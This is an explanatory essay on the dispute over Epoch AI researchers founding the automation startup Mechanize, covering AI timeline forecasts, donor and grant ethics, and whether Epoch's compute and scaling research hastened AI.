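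Patel and a Princeton student have since compared the training data and model designs that researchers used between 2019 and 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better model designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and at generating artificial text. Patel argues that an AI could do this kind of work without expertise outside AI research. That makes a fast cycle more plausible, but doesn't show that it could continue for long on the same chips.

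Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in 2026 he thought it was at least most of a decade away, and AI's success in mathematics did a lot to change his mind. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics because researchers can easily measure whether an idea works. If he is right, systems one or two generations after GPT-6 could produce as much progress in a year as occurred between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

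Kokotajlo's view has changed less. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote their scenario *AI 2027* (2025), they considered 2027 the single most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, though their medians were somewhat later. In the debate, Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. Patel goes a little further in the summary, saying that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence that year.

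These numbers affect the case for Mechanize. Suppose hastening AI does good if superintelligence is far away and harm if it is near. If the chance that it is near is 20%, hastening AI does net harm only if the harm in the near case is more than four times the benefit in the far case. If the chance is 50%, the harm only has to be larger than the benefit. If the harm could include human extinction, a factor of four makes little difference. So the founders can no longer rely mainly on long timelines, even if Erdil's estimates are right. Their case also depends on AI treating people well, which was the other big disagreement in the debate. Erdil said in 2025 that he saw no evidence that more capable AIs would turn against people.

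### When will anyone know who was right?

A median of 2045 means that AI is as likely to arrive before that year as after it. Nothing that has happened by 2026 can contradict that estimate, and even full automation in 2035 wouldn't prove it unreasonable. Forecasters who repeatedly revise a date in the same direction are probably learning too slowly, because their next revision is predictable. One shift of about five years isn't enough to show that Erdil is learning too slowly.

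His estimate for the period before 2029 is easier to score. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The table uses 20% for Erdil and 50% for Kokotajlo, although Kokotajlo's real figure is higher.

| Intelligence explosion before 2029? | Erdil's score | Kokotajlo's score |
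|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 | (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 |
| No | (0 − 0.2)² = 0.04 | (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25 |

Even this result wouldn't settle much. Someone who trusts the two forecasts equally today should put about 62% on Erdil's if no explosion comes, since he gave that outcome 80% and Kokotajlo gave it 50%. If one does come, about 71% should go to Kokotajlo's. (There may also be more urgent things to think about.)

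The predictions for 2027 can be checked first. If AI hasn't fully automated AI research by the end of that year, Kokotajlo will have been only slightly wrong, because he thought the odds were close to even. Erdil's prediction about games is bolder. If he meant "any" literally, a single game that AI can't beat would refute it, and Steam sells more than 100,000 games. The laundry prediction will be simpler to judge, because anyone can time a robot against a person.

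## Did the founders or Epoch break faith with funders and the safety community?

Nobody has shown that the founders or Epoch broke a promise. Open Philanthropy paid for research on AI trends, Epoch delivered it, and Open Philanthropy has given Epoch more money since Mechanize launched than it did before. But Epoch had also raised money and hired staff among people who feared AI. Many of them thought Epoch was an ally, and its leaders had not made clear to all of them how much their own views had changed.

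### Did Epoch present itself as a safety organisation?

In February 2023 Sevilla posted Epoch's impact report on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked for donations. *EA and LW Forum Weekly Summary 30th Jan 5th Feb 2023* (2023) describes Epoch as a research group forecasting transformative AI. Epoch then had nine full-time staff and wanted to raise $7.07 million to cover two years from September 2023. It was still advertising jobs on the forum in December 2024. One forum member argued that readers could reasonably assume Epoch broadly agreed with them, because it asked for their money and job applications without any disclaimer. The same person found no mention of the safety community in the posts.

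In a post that thezvi copied, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said Epoch's people had "clearly communicated safety priorities online". His evidence was a comment Sevilla had written three months before the launch, saying that he took AI risks seriously and thought they were worth preparing for. The comment is evidence only about Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch, and it doesn't commit even him to much, since a person can take AI risks seriously and still think that slowing AI down would do more harm than good. In another post that January, Sevilla had called slowing AI development a mistake.

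Still, some people did think Epoch was focused on existential risks (x-risks), meaning risks to humanity's survival, and they thought so before Mechanize launched. In a LessWrong thread that meemi started in January 2025 about who had paid for FrontierMath, a commenter called Epoch "apparently x-risk focused". After the launch, another critic admitted to having believed the same thing. The critic acknowledged that Epoch had been explicit that reducing such risks was not its purpose, but said they had only just learned this.

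The founders' defenders say the three had openly disagreed with the safety community. Besiroglu denied ever belonging to it, and as Tao Lin remembered it, none of the three had ever opposed acceleration. Barnett had the longest public record of disagreement. One defender said he had been publicly arguing against slowing AI for at least two and a half years. He doubted that any single AI would become strong enough to take over the world, and he argued that a civilisation of AIs might be worth as much as a human one. One listener thought the last hour of his podcast debate with Erdil came close to mocking the safety community's arguments.

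Sevilla said he had helped start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and that the evidence had made him more sceptical of the risks. He said he had tried to be open about this, but had changed his mind often and found it time-consuming to tell people about every change. That is believable, and it also explains how donors could have an outdated idea of his views.

The charge that Epoch posed as a safety organisation mostly fails. Epoch described its work accurately, though it let a misunderstanding that benefited it continue. The charge is weakest against Barnett, whose views were public, and somewhat stronger against Besiroglu, who helped lead Epoch while it was raising the money. At least one critic who had accused Barnett of betrayal later drew the same distinction between them.

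### Did safety money pay for Mechanize?

Early in 2025 a critic on Manifund, a website where people fund charitable projects, asked whether Open Philanthropy supplied 75% of Epoch's money. Epoch AI listed $14.5 million in large donations at about that time, and Open Philanthropy had given 91% of it. (This leaves out small donations and what clients paid for particular projects.)

The table gives the dates and sums that Epoch AI lists, including the grants that Open Philanthropy made under its new name, Coefficient Giving.

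| Date | Amount | Published purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support for research on machine learning trends and forecasts of transformative AI |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" related to AI |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support for research on the pace of AI progress, and for forecasts of advanced AI and its economic effects |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support for research on the trajectory and impact of AI |
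| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | A public tracker of data centres |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing power |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

Open Philanthropy clearly had safety in mind, since it placed the founding grant and the next three in its focus area of "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". But the stated purpose of each grant was to find out how fast AI was moving and what might follow. Open Philanthropy listed AI's economic impacts among the subjects of the 2023 grant, and Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil went on to study them. None of the grant descriptions mentions slowing AI down. The full agreements aren't public, so they could contain undisclosed conditions. Barnett said that, as far as he knew, his funding never came with a condition of that kind.

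The April 2023 grant covered 98% of what Epoch had requested two months earlier, and the budget ran until September 2025. So Open Philanthropy's money was very probably still funding part of the founders' salaries when they decided to leave.

On LessWrong, one commenter wrote that Open Philanthropy had "basically" funded Mechanize. Another called this very misleading because it suggested that the funder had chosen to back the company. The first commenter agreed and promised to edit the claim, but still thought the grants had very probably supported early work on the startup through the founders' salaries. The commenter looked for proof but found only that the founders had studied job automation while at Epoch, which was publicly known. Barnett said that Mechanize was a new and separate company and that none of its money came from the donations that had once supported him, and nobody has produced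 evidence against this.

The remaining claim is about skills and reputation. Epoch gave the founders several years to develop their ideas and made them well known, and they took the ideas and the reputation with them when they left. One forum member compared this to a young lawyer who learns the trade at an environmental charity and then goes straight to a well-paid job at a timber company, whom most environmentalists would call a sellout.

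Barnett replied that it was absurd to expect people to follow a past funder's wishes forever. The forum member answered that the restriction needn't last forever. Governments often bar departing officials from certain jobs for a limited time, partly because even the appearance of profiting from public service is damaging. But the same person would probably not have blamed Barnett, and for good reason. The charity and the timber company are open opponents, so the lawyer knows which side is paying. Epoch, by contrast, took no side on AI progress, and its clients included AI companies.

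If three Epoch researchers had instead left to campaign for a pause in AI development, few people would have said they had betrayed OpenAI and Google, which had also paid for Epoch's work. That suggests much of the anger was about what the founders chose to do next, rather than about their leaving. The comparison is imperfect because Open Philanthropy had given Epoch much more money than any company had, and had given it as a donation, whereas the companies were buying something.

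Holly Elmore's words "traitor" and "sellout" seem too strong. A sellout abandons a principle for gain, but the founders were acting on views they already held. Barnett still considers himself an effective altruist. He compared the reaction to that of a cult, then conceded that the word "cult" had probably inflamed the argument more than it clarified it. Some of his critics thought Elmore had only said what many people felt.

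### Did Epoch's benchmarks or staff time go into the company?

Habryka wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks. Others repeated this as if he had reported that Mechanize was using them. One critic wrote that the founders were "allegedly" building on results that safety funding had paid for, but admitted not knowing which results.

Barnett denied it, saying Mechanize did not plan on "meaningfully" using benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs. When a forum member pointed out that "meaningfully" left a lot of room for interpretation, Barnett objected that people were treating an accusation made without evidence as credible until he disproved it. He was right that accusers should bring evidence, but a promise to use none of that earlier work would have been easier to check.

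The suspicion had some basis. In January 2025 an Epoch employee confirmed in meemi's thread that Epoch was developing a benchmark for computer use, which tests whether AI can operate a computer as a person does. The employee's best guess was that the benchmark would stay private and under Epoch's control as far as feasible, but the employee wouldn't promise that on Epoch's behalf. Three months later, Mechanize announced that it would simulate computer work, which required similar knowledge. There is no public evidence that any code or tasks passed from one project to the other, and GBA Eval, the one benchmark Mechanize has released, doesn't resemble anything Epoch is known to have been making.

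The founders almost certainly did some work on Mechanize while Epoch still employed them, since they had investors and announced the company before Besiroglu and Erdil left. They may have done that work in their own time, but nobody has said when the three began or whether they used working hours. Epoch could answer most of this by publishing the dates when the founders told Sevilla about the company and when they stopped working on anything related to it.

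The clearest thing the founders took with them from Epoch was Erdil and Barnett's idea that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary work. But Epoch had published the idea, so anyone could read it, including Mechanize's competitors.

### Did Epoch endorse the move?

The only thing Epoch did that resembled an endorsement was repost the announcement. The repost looked like more than a courtesy because of what Sevilla was saying about AI that week.

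He wrote that on balance he supported faster AI development, so that people could benefit from it sooner. His median date for nearly full automation was 2045, and he put the chance that AI would turn out bad for humanity at 15%. He wasn't very worried about a violent AI takeover, but he was worried about a few people gaining too much power and about gradual disempowerment. He opposed export controls and thought things would go better if AI spread gradually as an ordinary technology than if a small group gained it as a military advantage.

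Some critics concluded that the risk of catastrophe played no real part in how Sevilla ran Epoch. Others replied that someone who sees a 15% chance of a bad outcome isn't dismissing the risk, and that many people in the safety community also count gradual disempowerment as a catastrophe. The disagreement was partly about what "AI risk" means, since Sevilla seems quite worried about powerful people misusing AI but unconcerned about an AI seizing power.

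Sevilla replied on the forum that these were his personal views and that his staff held many different ones. He thought this range of views helped Epoch work out what would happen. He noted that *AI 2027*, which he disagreed with, relied heavily on Epoch's research. He also corrected a rumour that he was leaving for Mechanize, writing that he would stay as director. He said he had turned down chances to join major AI labs because he thought his work at Epoch did more good.

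This is a reasonable defence of Epoch as an institution, and nothing suggests that it gave Mechanize money or any other help. But the people who saw sympathy in the repost were right, since Epoch's director agreed with the founders that AI should arrive sooner. For that reason, a neutral organisation would have done better to leave the congratulations to personal accounts.

### Should Epoch have offered money back?

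Funders could have a case for a refund even if nobody lied. Epoch may have described itself honestly in 2023 and then changed while still spending money from people who would not have funded the Epoch of 2025. A forum member compared this to a progressive campaign group that turns moderate. Such a group shouldn't spend progressives' donations on its new programme, so it should offer to return what is left or pass it to someone the donors would support.

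Epoch may have had roughly $3.4 million to $5.1 million in unspent grants at the launch, plus the $8.5 million grant from April 2025 if that had already arrived. This estimate assumes that Epoch spent each grant evenly. About $1.3 million would have remained from the April 2023 grant, which Epoch had budgeted to spend over two years. The next grant was also meant to last two years. Epoch dates it to April 2024, which would have left about $2.1 million. *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025), published by Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gives February 2025, which would have left about $3.8 million.

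There are several arguments against a refund, some of which the person who raised the idea acknowledged. Epoch changed much less than the campaign group did, because it kept producing the same kind of research. Donors who wanted data and forecasts received them. It is also unclear whose change of mind would oblige Epoch to repay donors, since its staff disagreed with one another and its director's opinions were not official policy. Another forum member asked whether 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the same movement, should repay its donors because it had decided to concentrate on AI. Charities often change direction, and few could plan more than a few months ahead if every change led to a refund.

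Open Philanthropy's later grants are better evidence than any of these comparisons. It knew about Mechanize and Sevilla's views, and it has since given Epoch at least $26 million, compared with at most $21.8 million before. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also gave Epoch $646,000 in 2026. Tallinn has worried about AI for many years and had donated $600,000 to Epoch himself in January 2025. If donors like these felt deceived, they could easily have declined to give more.

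Their renewed support doesn't fully settle the question, because they may have been unhappy with the three founders and still thought Epoch worth paying for. They also don't speak for the people who gave a few hundred dollars in 2023 because they were frightened of AI. Epoch could have offered to refund those donors at very little cost.

### May a research director put family first?

The angriest argument about Sevilla himself began when he explained why he wanted AI sooner. He wrote that he "selfishly" cared about himself, his friends and his family benefiting from it, and that getting explosive growth in ten years rather than 20 could matter a great deal to some of his older relatives. He said he would not endanger them and the rest of his generation to slightly reduce the chance that AI goes extremely badly in the long run. He added that such a decision wasn't his to make alone.

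Many effective altruists try to give everyone's interests equal weight, including those of people not yet born, so some were disappointed that he didn't. Jeff Kaufman, a long-standing member of the movement, replied that he could not recall anyone in it advocating complete impartiality. Effective altruists generally think people favour those close to them far too much, but that view doesn't require a man to care as much about a stranger as about his mother.

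A better objection is that favoring people close to you can be fine in private life but wrong at work. A politician may buy presents for her own mother, but she shouldn't give her mother's interests extra weight when she votes on a pension law. Perhaps people who work on AI have a similar duty to be impartial, if their work can endanger millions of people who haven't consented.

Defenders answered that Epoch can't help Sevilla's relatives in particular, because if AI cures a disease, it cures it for everybody. Politicians often say they want a better world for their children, and nobody calls that corruption, because their children benefit only if everyone else's do. On this view, Sevilla was expressing a preference for people alive today over future generations, a respectable position that many philosophers hold.

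That answer is good but incomplete, because some people alive today gain more from haste than others. Suppose that an 80-year-old has a 50% chance of dying in the next ten years, and a ten-year-old has a 0.1% chance. Suppose also that AI would prevent all deaths from the day it arrived, and that waiting ten years would make it completely safe. An 80-year-old who cared only about surviving should want to wait if the risk of AI killing everyone without the delay was above 50%, while a ten-year-old with the same goal should want to wait if it was above 0.1%. People who think mainly of their elderly parents can therefore disagree sharply with people who think mainly of their small children, even though AI would treat both families like everyone else's.

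The same reasoning applies to people who want AI to slow down. Many of them have children and say so, and critics rarely call that a conflict of interest. One forum member suspected that people were really criticising Sevilla for admitting a common motive while holding an unpopular view, and the reaction supports this. Attacking people for such admissions also teaches future directors to keep quiet, which would leave donors less informed.

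Epoch's director doesn't control when AI arrives, so his most important duty in the job is to report numbers honestly. His wish to see AI soon could influence which questions he picks or how he reads an uncertain trend, but readers can allow for that because he told them about it.

### What could better grant terms have prevented?

Open Philanthropy could not have stopped the founders from ever starting a company, but a few written rules would have settled most of the questions people later argued about.

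| Possible term | What it would have settled | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch tells donors when its leaders' views on AI risk change substantially | Whether donors knew whom they were supporting | Leaders change their minds often and may disagree |
| Donors pay one year at a time | How much unspent money was at stake | Staff have less security, and the funder gains power |
| Staff disclose plans for an AI company and stop related work | Whether the founders used Epoch's time | People may hide their plans for longer |
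| Unpublished benchmarks and tools stay with Epoch | Whether Mechanize could use them | Knowledge leaves with the people who have it |
| Staff wait a year before founding or joining an AI company | Whether they could turn their reputation into money at once | Good applicants may refuse, and courts may not enforce it |

The disclosure rule looks like the best trade-off, because it would burden honest employees little and would have dealt with the awkward month that Besiroglu and Erdil spent at Epoch after the launch. A mandatory one-year wait would be much harder to impose. California, where Mechanize is based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, so a funder would have to rely on goodwill or pay people to wait.

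Some members of the EA Forum concluded that organisations should hire people who share their funders' values. That makes sense for a campaign group, but a forecasting organisation needs people who disagree, because a staff made up entirely of people worried about AI may overlook evidence that they are wrong. One critic of Mechanize thought the founders had done the most harm by damaging trust in sceptics. Funders had supported sceptics, and colleagues had shared information with them freely, on the understanding that everyone was trying to make AI go well. If sceptics then use what they learned to build AI faster, funders will hesitate to support the next ones, and the forecasts will get worse. The founders would reply that they are trying to make AI go well by speeding up automation. They may be sincere, but that wouldn't reassure a funder who believes that speeding it up makes a good outcome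 less likely.

Epoch has since become clearer about where it stands. Early in 2025, it promised impartial research and wrote that its partnerships advanced the "responsible development of AI", a phrase that a worried donor could easily read as a commitment to safety. It now says the partnerships advance the public's understanding of AI. It also declares itself neutral on AI progress and accepts that some of its projects may speed AI up and others slow it down. It publishes the questions it asks before taking on a client, such as whether it will keep full editorial control and whether the results will be public. It promises to disclose any sponsorship or data-access agreement with industry, a point on which it had already had to apologise over FrontierMath. And it now names donors who give $70,000 or more, rather than only those who give over $100,000.

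These changes would make it hard for a new donor to mistake Epoch for a safety organisation. They don't cover employees who leave to start AI companies, and neither Epoch nor Coefficient Giving appears to have announced a rule on this. Coefficient Giving also doesn't appear to have tightened its control over how its grants are spent. It tied $3.3 million of its 2026 grants to particular uses and gave the other $22.7 million as general support, the same kind of grant that had helped pay the founders' salaries.

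## Did Epoch's trend research speed up AI?

Epoch accepts that its trend research has been useful to people who build AI. Nobody has shown that the research made AI arrive measurably earlier, and if it did, the difference is probably days or weeks. It is even harder to show that the research did more harm than good, because governments and safety researchers used the same figures to prepare for AI.

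Six months before Mechanize launched, Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast about catastrophic risks from AI, asked Sevilla whether Epoch's research speeds up AI. Sevilla replied that "to an extent this is true", because people who understand AI better can build better AI (AXRP, *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, 2024). But he didn't think the work was critical to AI companies, since they already knew much of what Epoch published. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists its work on scaling laws among the projects that "may help advance the state of the art".

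### How a published trend could hasten AI

Trend research could speed up AI in at least four ways, each of which would leave different evidence. (Benchmarks could also give labs something to train towards, but that is a separate issue.)

| What the research might do | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Draw investment by making progress look predictable | Investors who spent more, or spent sooner, because of it |
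| Tell developers where returns are highest | A lab that changed its training plans because of a result it didn't already have |
| Make companies or countries race | Spending that rose after Epoch's figures showed a rival ahead |
| Train people who then join or found AI companies | Former staff doing work they couldn't have done without Epoch |

Sevilla's defence is strongest on what developers can learn. Three of Epoch's best-known studies help to test it.

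### The growth of computing power

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much computation was used to train 123 important AI systems going back to 1952, and fitted trend lines to the estimates. Until about 2010 the amount doubled roughly every 20 months, about as fast as chips improved. After that it doubled about every six months. From late 2015, large companies also trained some models with 10 to 100 times as much computation as the usual trend, and the amount used for these doubled about every ten months. There were fewer than 20 such models, and Sevilla and colleagues were not confident that they formed a separate group.

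OpenAI had published a similar result four years earlier, in 2018, when its researchers Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez studied 15 systems and found that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. Sevilla and colleagues thank Hernandez in their paper, along with Jack Clark, who had by then co-founded Anthropic with Amodei. So people at the leading labs knew about the trend before Epoch existed, and some knew about the new study too.

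Epoch's founders added a public dataset three times the size of earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* describes Epoch as among the first to monitor training compute systematically. That description is fair, since OpenAI's study was a blog post with one later addendum.

The new growth rate was also much lower than OpenAI's. Over five years, computing power grows about 200,000-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months, as OpenAI estimated, but only about 1,000-fold if it doubles every six months, as Epoch did. The correction could therefore have discouraged investors who had relied on OpenAI's figure. It could also have reassured them, because slower growth can last longer. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser had used OpenAI's rate to argue that costs, chip supplies and engineering problems would soon end the boom, and that argument is weaker at Epoch's rate.

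### A mistake in DeepMind's formula

The Chinchilla study is the closest Epoch came to giving developers technical advice. In 2022 DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find out how a lab should divide a fixed amount of computing power between a bigger model and more training text. It then trained a model called Chinchilla according to the answer. One of its three methods used this formula:

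prediction error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model and the training text became.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues checked DeepMind's published constants. They didn't have the original results, so they worked out the numbers from the position and colour of each dot on a chart in DeepMind's paper. This gave them 240 usable data points, which the constants fitted badly. DeepMind had also reported a margin of error so narrow that it would have required about 600,000 training runs.

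One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed that the fit was poor because the fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early. Rounding in the published paper made the fit even worse.

DeepMind's faulty constants implied that a lab should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants gave about 20, which agreed with DeepMind's other two methods and with the ratio it had already used to train Chinchilla.

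A lab that had trusted the faulty formula could have gained at most about six weeks from the correction. With the corrected constants and a computing budget like Chinchilla's, training on 70 tokens per parameter takes about 17% more computing power than training on 20 to reach the same error. If a lab's computing power grows fourfold each year, it grows 17% in about six weeks. Nobody has identified a lab that made the mistake.

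Many developers now deliberately train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because smaller models cost less to run after training. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirmed DeepMind's practical advice. Academics who had used the faulty constants in their own theories probably benefited more from Epoch's correction than any leading lab did.

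### How fast training methods improve

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) extended the same formula to measure how quickly training methods had improved. It used the scores of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. In its version of the formula, each parameter and each token counts for more each year, as if the model and its training text had grown. The paper then estimated the rate of growth that would explain the scores.

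The computing power needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, it would have fallen 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues warned that this figure was an extrapolation and that they hadn't seen a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. Physical computing power grew about a million-fold over the same period.

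Later work suggests that much of the average gain came from a few big jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that for very small models, methods may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than hardware did. For models of the size labs trained in 2023, 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer. Most of the rest came from the better balance between model size and amount of training text recommended in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper.

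Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, so the labs learned of both advances from Google and DeepMind. Ho and colleagues calculated that DeepMind's advice cut the computing power needed to between a half and a quarter of its previous level. With computing power growing fourfold a year, that reduction equals six to twelve months of growth, compared with six weeks at most for Epoch's correction.

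An average rate of improvement is also of little use to an engineer. Ho and colleagues said their method couldn't reliably measure the value of particular inventions. They did estimate that the transformer cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, but by 2024 every leading lab had used it for years. Their finding that bigger models and datasets explained 60–95% of progress might encourage a company to buy more chips, though OpenAI had already acted on that idea when it trained GPT-3 in 2020.

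In all three cases, then, the leading labs already knew the most useful part. People outside them learned more.

### Who has used Epoch's figures

Sevilla wrote that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, relied heavily on Epoch's work. Both reached many readers who would never read a paper on scaling laws.

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner used Epoch's estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-2. He also used Epoch's studies of image recognition and language to estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for the same performance by about a factor of three each year. He extended both trends to the end of 2027, added expected improvements in how people use models, and concluded that by then AI could plausibly do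 an AI researcher's job.

Aschenbrenner, a former lab insider, noted that labs don't publish their own data on efficiency. He used Epoch's public estimates to make his argument, and without them he would have had less evidence to show a sceptical reader.

The *AI 2027* scenario used Epoch's figures for chips. Its supplement, Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), extended Epoch's finding that chips become about 1.35 times as efficient each year. Dean also expected chip production to grow 1.65-fold a year. Together, these rates implied that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow about 2.25-fold a year, or tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027. Dean also compared Epoch's estimates of how many chips Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta owned with his own.

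The two works used Epoch's figures to argue both for caution and for building faster. *AI 2027* warned about losing control of AI. Aschenbrenner worried about safety too, but he also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, and he later started an investment fund.

Among the labs, Google DeepMind is the best-documented user of Epoch's research. It paid for Epoch's report *AI in 2030*, which concluded that companies could probably overcome limits on power, chips and data until the end of the decade. It also worked with Epoch on the "Rosetta Stone", a way to compare models that have taken different tests. In Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026), the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah says that his company uses this method on its unreleased models and that the method supports "a wide variety of decision-making". Shah's colleagues were also trying to adapt it to forecast dangerous capabilities.

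This is good evidence that a leading lab found Epoch's work useful. Shah doesn't say whether any of those decisions made a model arrive sooner, and some of them may have concerned safety.

Google DeepMind's reasons for buying *AI in 2030* are less clear, since it presumably knows its own plans for chips and power better than Epoch does. It may have wanted a second opinion. A lab can also benefit when an independent organisation tells investors and governments that growth can continue, even if the lab already believes it.

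Epoch has also sold research and consultations directly to investors. In 2025, Sequoia Capital Global Equities paid for research on what happens as labs spend more on reinforcement learning. Bridgewater Associates, one of the world's largest hedge funds, has paid for consultations. On its *Work with our experts* page, Epoch offers clients forecasts of the AI market to guide business decisions, with answers within 24 hours.

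These sales show that investors valued the research, but good research can also lead a client to invest less. Investors appear on Epoch's list only from 2025, and Dean estimates that the world had already spent $270 billion on AI data centres in 2024.

### Computing limits in law

President Biden's 2023 executive order set stricter rules for models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Sevilla told Filan he had a "big suspicion" that officials had looked at Epoch's data to choose this number. No model had reached it, but companies would plausibly try within a year or so. Sevilla said he didn't know exactly how officials had chosen it, so his account is a plausible guess, and he has an interest in its being true.

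The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10^25. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) used Epoch's database to forecast how many models would pass each threshold by 2028. Epoch AI itself projects that about 30 models will be above 10^26 at the start of 2027 and more than 200 at the start of 2030. A regulator who planned to inspect every such model could use these figures to decide how many inspectors to hire.

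The same projection could also help companies that want less regulation. Epoch doesn't recommend policies, but it says it might point out that a government would have to raise a threshold over time to keep the number of affected developers small, and supporters of lighter rules could quote that.

Good data doesn't guarantee that a rule will last, either. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A month later xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch estimates was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

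### Investors and lagging developers are outsiders too

Sevilla's main argument for publishing is that it gives the public a lot of information while adding little to what the leading labs know. In its 2025 mission statement, Epoch AI said that by default a few people close to the technology would know most about it, while politicians, journalists and outside researchers would see only part of the picture, and see it late. A finance ministry that doesn't know computing power is growing fourfold a year may plan for the job market to change more slowly than it does.

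But investors are outsiders too, and the same statement lists investment first among the decisions that need up-to-date data. Developers who have fallen behind are also outsiders. For example, Epoch's newsletter explained the technical innovations in DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. DeepSeek had already published these, but a clear explanation could still save a smaller developer some time.

Filan raised another difficulty by asking whether Epoch might understand AI trends better than the labs. He cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that careful amateur forecasters can do about as well as intelligence analysts who see secret documents. Sevilla said that to some extent it might, because Epoch looks at the overall picture while companies focus on the details. If so, even the leading labs could learn something from Epoch. That is compatible with the three studies, because a lab can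 know far more about its own models and still benefit from a good overview of the industry.

There is little sign that the growth of computing power sped up after 2022. It should have if publication had drawn in a great deal of extra investment. Training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, or fourfold a year, and Sevilla still gave the rate as fourfold in October 2024. Epoch AI reports on its *AI scaling* page that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

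This is only a rough test, because growth might have slowed without Epoch. For the very largest models, Sevilla and colleagues had measured a slower doubling time of ten months, so growth among those models may have sped up. But OpenAI released ChatGPT nine months after their paper, and its 100 million users were a much more obvious reason to invest than the paper's doubling times.

There is even less evidence that Epoch pushed AI companies to race each other. Epoch has estimated how many chips each big technology company owns, and it tracks the construction of large data centres through satellite images and building permits. A company could use this data to see that a rival was pulling ahead, but no lab is known to have raised its spending in response. Big labs also hear about rivals from chip suppliers and new employees.

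The nearest documented case is a report on Germany's AI computing strategy. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a German think tank, told Epoch that the report had relied heavily on Epoch's database to compare Germany with the rest of the world, and that it had informed conversations with senior policymakers. Figures like these could persuade a country to build more data centres, though Fox doesn't say that this happened in Germany.

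### What the staff learned

The Mechanize founders' careers show that Epoch trained people who later built AI, but not whether its charts influenced investors or its papers helped labs.

"Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt" had four authors, three of whom later founded Mechanize. At Epoch they learned how researchers measure AI progress and met people who would later matter to a startup. But they probably didn't learn to build RL environments there, since that takes different skills from fitting curves to published results. Besiroglu's earlier jobs might also have prepared him to start an AI company even if he had never worked at Epoch.

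Critics who hold Mechanize against Epoch should also give Epoch credit for the work of other former staff. Marius Hobbhahn, who worked on the 2022 compute study and helped found Epoch, left to start Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people. Lennart Heim went to RAND to work on policy.

Sevilla has said that incubating companies isn't Epoch's purpose, but that it is natural for staff to leave and start them. If former employees want to make money from work they did at Epoch, Epoch may negotiate a fair price with them. So Epoch doesn't try to stop its staff from taking their research into industry.

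The effect is probably small. Even if Epoch were entirely responsible for Mechanize's existence, the earlier rough estimate is that the company speeds up AI by less than a day a year. That estimate doesn't include Besiroglu and Erdil's work at Google, where they have far more computing power.

### How much earlier, and at what cost?

Epoch has accepted that its work was useful to developers, and Google DeepMind's use of the Rosetta Stone confirms it. That alone is weak evidence that the work sped up AI, because developers can find something useful without it making AI arrive sooner.

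To make AI arrive measurably earlier, Epoch's research would have had to change something large, most plausibly investment. When computing power grows fourfold a year, it grows by 1% in about 2.6 days. So if Epoch's work led companies to have 1% more computing power, AI would arrive about 2.6 days sooner, assuming that computing power determines the pace of progress. Dean estimated the world's spending on AI data centres at $400 billion for 2025, so even this small effect would have required about $4 billion of extra spending that year.

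The table shows what larger effects would mean. For people who want more time to prepare, the last column shows how much better preparation would have to be to make up for the lost days, assuming AI would otherwise be five years away.

| Extra computing power because of Epoch | AI arrives earlier by | Improvement in preparation that would make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6 days | 0.14% |
| 5% | 13 days | 0.7% |
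| 10% | 25 days | 1.4% |
| 50% | 107 days | 6.2% |

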